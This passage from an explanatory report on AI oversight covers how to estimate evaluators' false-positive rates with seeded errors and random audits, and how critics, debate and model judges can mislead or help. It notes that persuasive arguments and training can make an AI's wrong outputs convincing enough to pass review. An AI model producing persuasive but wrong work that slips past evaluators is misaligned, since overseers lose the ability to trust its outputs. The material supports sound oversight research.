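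Forty seeded errors are also too few for most comparisons between people. If a colleague approves 18 of the 40, or 45%, the 15-point difference has a margin of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain it. If an evaluator catches all 40, the formula gives a misleading margin of zero. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors instead gives a rough upper limit on the rate at which that evaluator approves errors, here 7.5%.

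The estimate also makes it possible to work out how many real errors got through. Suppose the evaluator rejected 54 of the other 360 outputs, or 15%, and known correct outputs show that they wrongly reject 5% of good work. If *e* is the share of the 360 that are wrong, then:

0.15 = 0.7*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*)

This gives an *e* of about 15%, or 55 wrong outputs, of which the evaluator approved about 17. If the false positive rate were 16% instead of 30%, the evaluator would have approved about 7 wrong outputs, and if it were 44%, about 31.

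These calculations assume that evaluators miss seeded errors as often as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average, and harder to catch, than the natural bugs in their comparison. But people had already caught all of those natural bugs, so the comparison leaves out the natural errors that are hardest to notice. If training has made a model's own mistakes especially convincing, an organisation that seeds obvious errors will underestimate the false positive rate.

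### Untimed audits of a sample

An audit avoids this problem by using the system's own outputs. The organisation takes a random sample of the outputs an evaluator has approved and asks experts to check them without a time limit. If the experts check 100 of the evaluator's 306 approved outputs and find that 8 are wrong, the organisation can estimate that 8% of all 306 are wrong, with a margin of about 5 percentage points.

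This 8% is the share of approved outputs that are wrong, not the false positive rate. To calculate that rate, the organisation also needs to know how many rejected outputs were wrong, so the auditors should check a sample of those too.

Audits and seeded errors can also check each other. In the example, the seeded errors suggest that 7 to 31 of the 306 approved outputs (2% to 10%) are wrong. If the audit found that 20% were wrong, the natural errors would probably be harder to catch than the seeded ones.

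Auditing every output would be impractical, but a modest random sample is enough to reveal a large problem. The sample should be random because auditing only suspicious outputs would miss errors that look convincing. Auditors can also be wrong, particularly if they see the first evaluator's verdict or the same persuasive explanation that evaluator saw. Their judgement should be more independent if they don't see the verdict and they attempt the problem before reading the explanation.

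### When the aid itself is persuasive

Any aid that influences evaluators can also mislead them. Khan and colleagues tested this by selecting more and more persuasive arguments. As the arguments became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, where the selection helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

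The debate result is encouraging, but it comes from questions where a debater with the correct answer could usually support it with quotes from the story. It is unclear whether honest debaters would have the same advantage on questions without such evidence. Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may have missed effective ways to defend a wrong answer.

A critic can mislead people even when everything it reports is true, because they may take a lack of criticism as a sign that the output is correct. Suppose an evaluator approves 40% of wrong outputs without a critic. With one, the evaluator approves 10% of the wrong outputs it criticises and 80% of those it does not. If the critic finds a fault in 70% of wrong outputs, the evaluator approves 31% of wrong outputs overall. If it finds a fault in only 40%, the evaluator approves 52%, which is more than without the critic. In this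 example, the critic reduces wrong approvals only if it finds a fault in more than about 57% of wrong outputs.

Saunders and colleagues found evidence that models can sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. A critic's failure to name a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the answer is sound, so an organisation that tests a critic should also measure how evaluators handle wrong outputs that the critic misses.

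### Replacing people with model judges

On some tasks, model judges can now be more accurate than people. In 2024, the best model judge that Khan and colleagues tested was right in 76% of debates, compared with 88% for people. But a year later, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported that models told to judge as if they were people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

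Model judges can respond differently to the same aid. In one setup in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Developers should therefore test the judge they plan to use with the aid it will receive.

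Khan and colleagues found several biases in their judges, which were models from 2023 and early 2024. The judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them. They also tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, with more than 98% confidence both times. Newer judges may have fewer of these problems, but in Wu's choice-blindness study, several models accepted a false account of their own earlier choice.

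A model judge may also make the same mistake on every similar output, so collecting more of its verdicts may not help. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of several GPT-4 Turbo verdicts reduced errors by 19% in debates but slightly lowered accuracy with a single adviser. Combining different people's verdicts improved accuracy in both cases. A judge that closely resembles the model it evaluates may share its blind spots, which is one possible reason Kirchner's method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover.

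The failed probe in the study by Wen and colleagues suggests that reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. An organisation that uses a model judge still needs people to audit a sample of its verdicts. The organisation can also test the judge on thousands of seeded errors at little cost, which makes the margin of error on the judge's estimated false positive rate very small. But the estimate can still be far from the real rate if the seeded errors are unlike the mistakes that the evaluated system makes.
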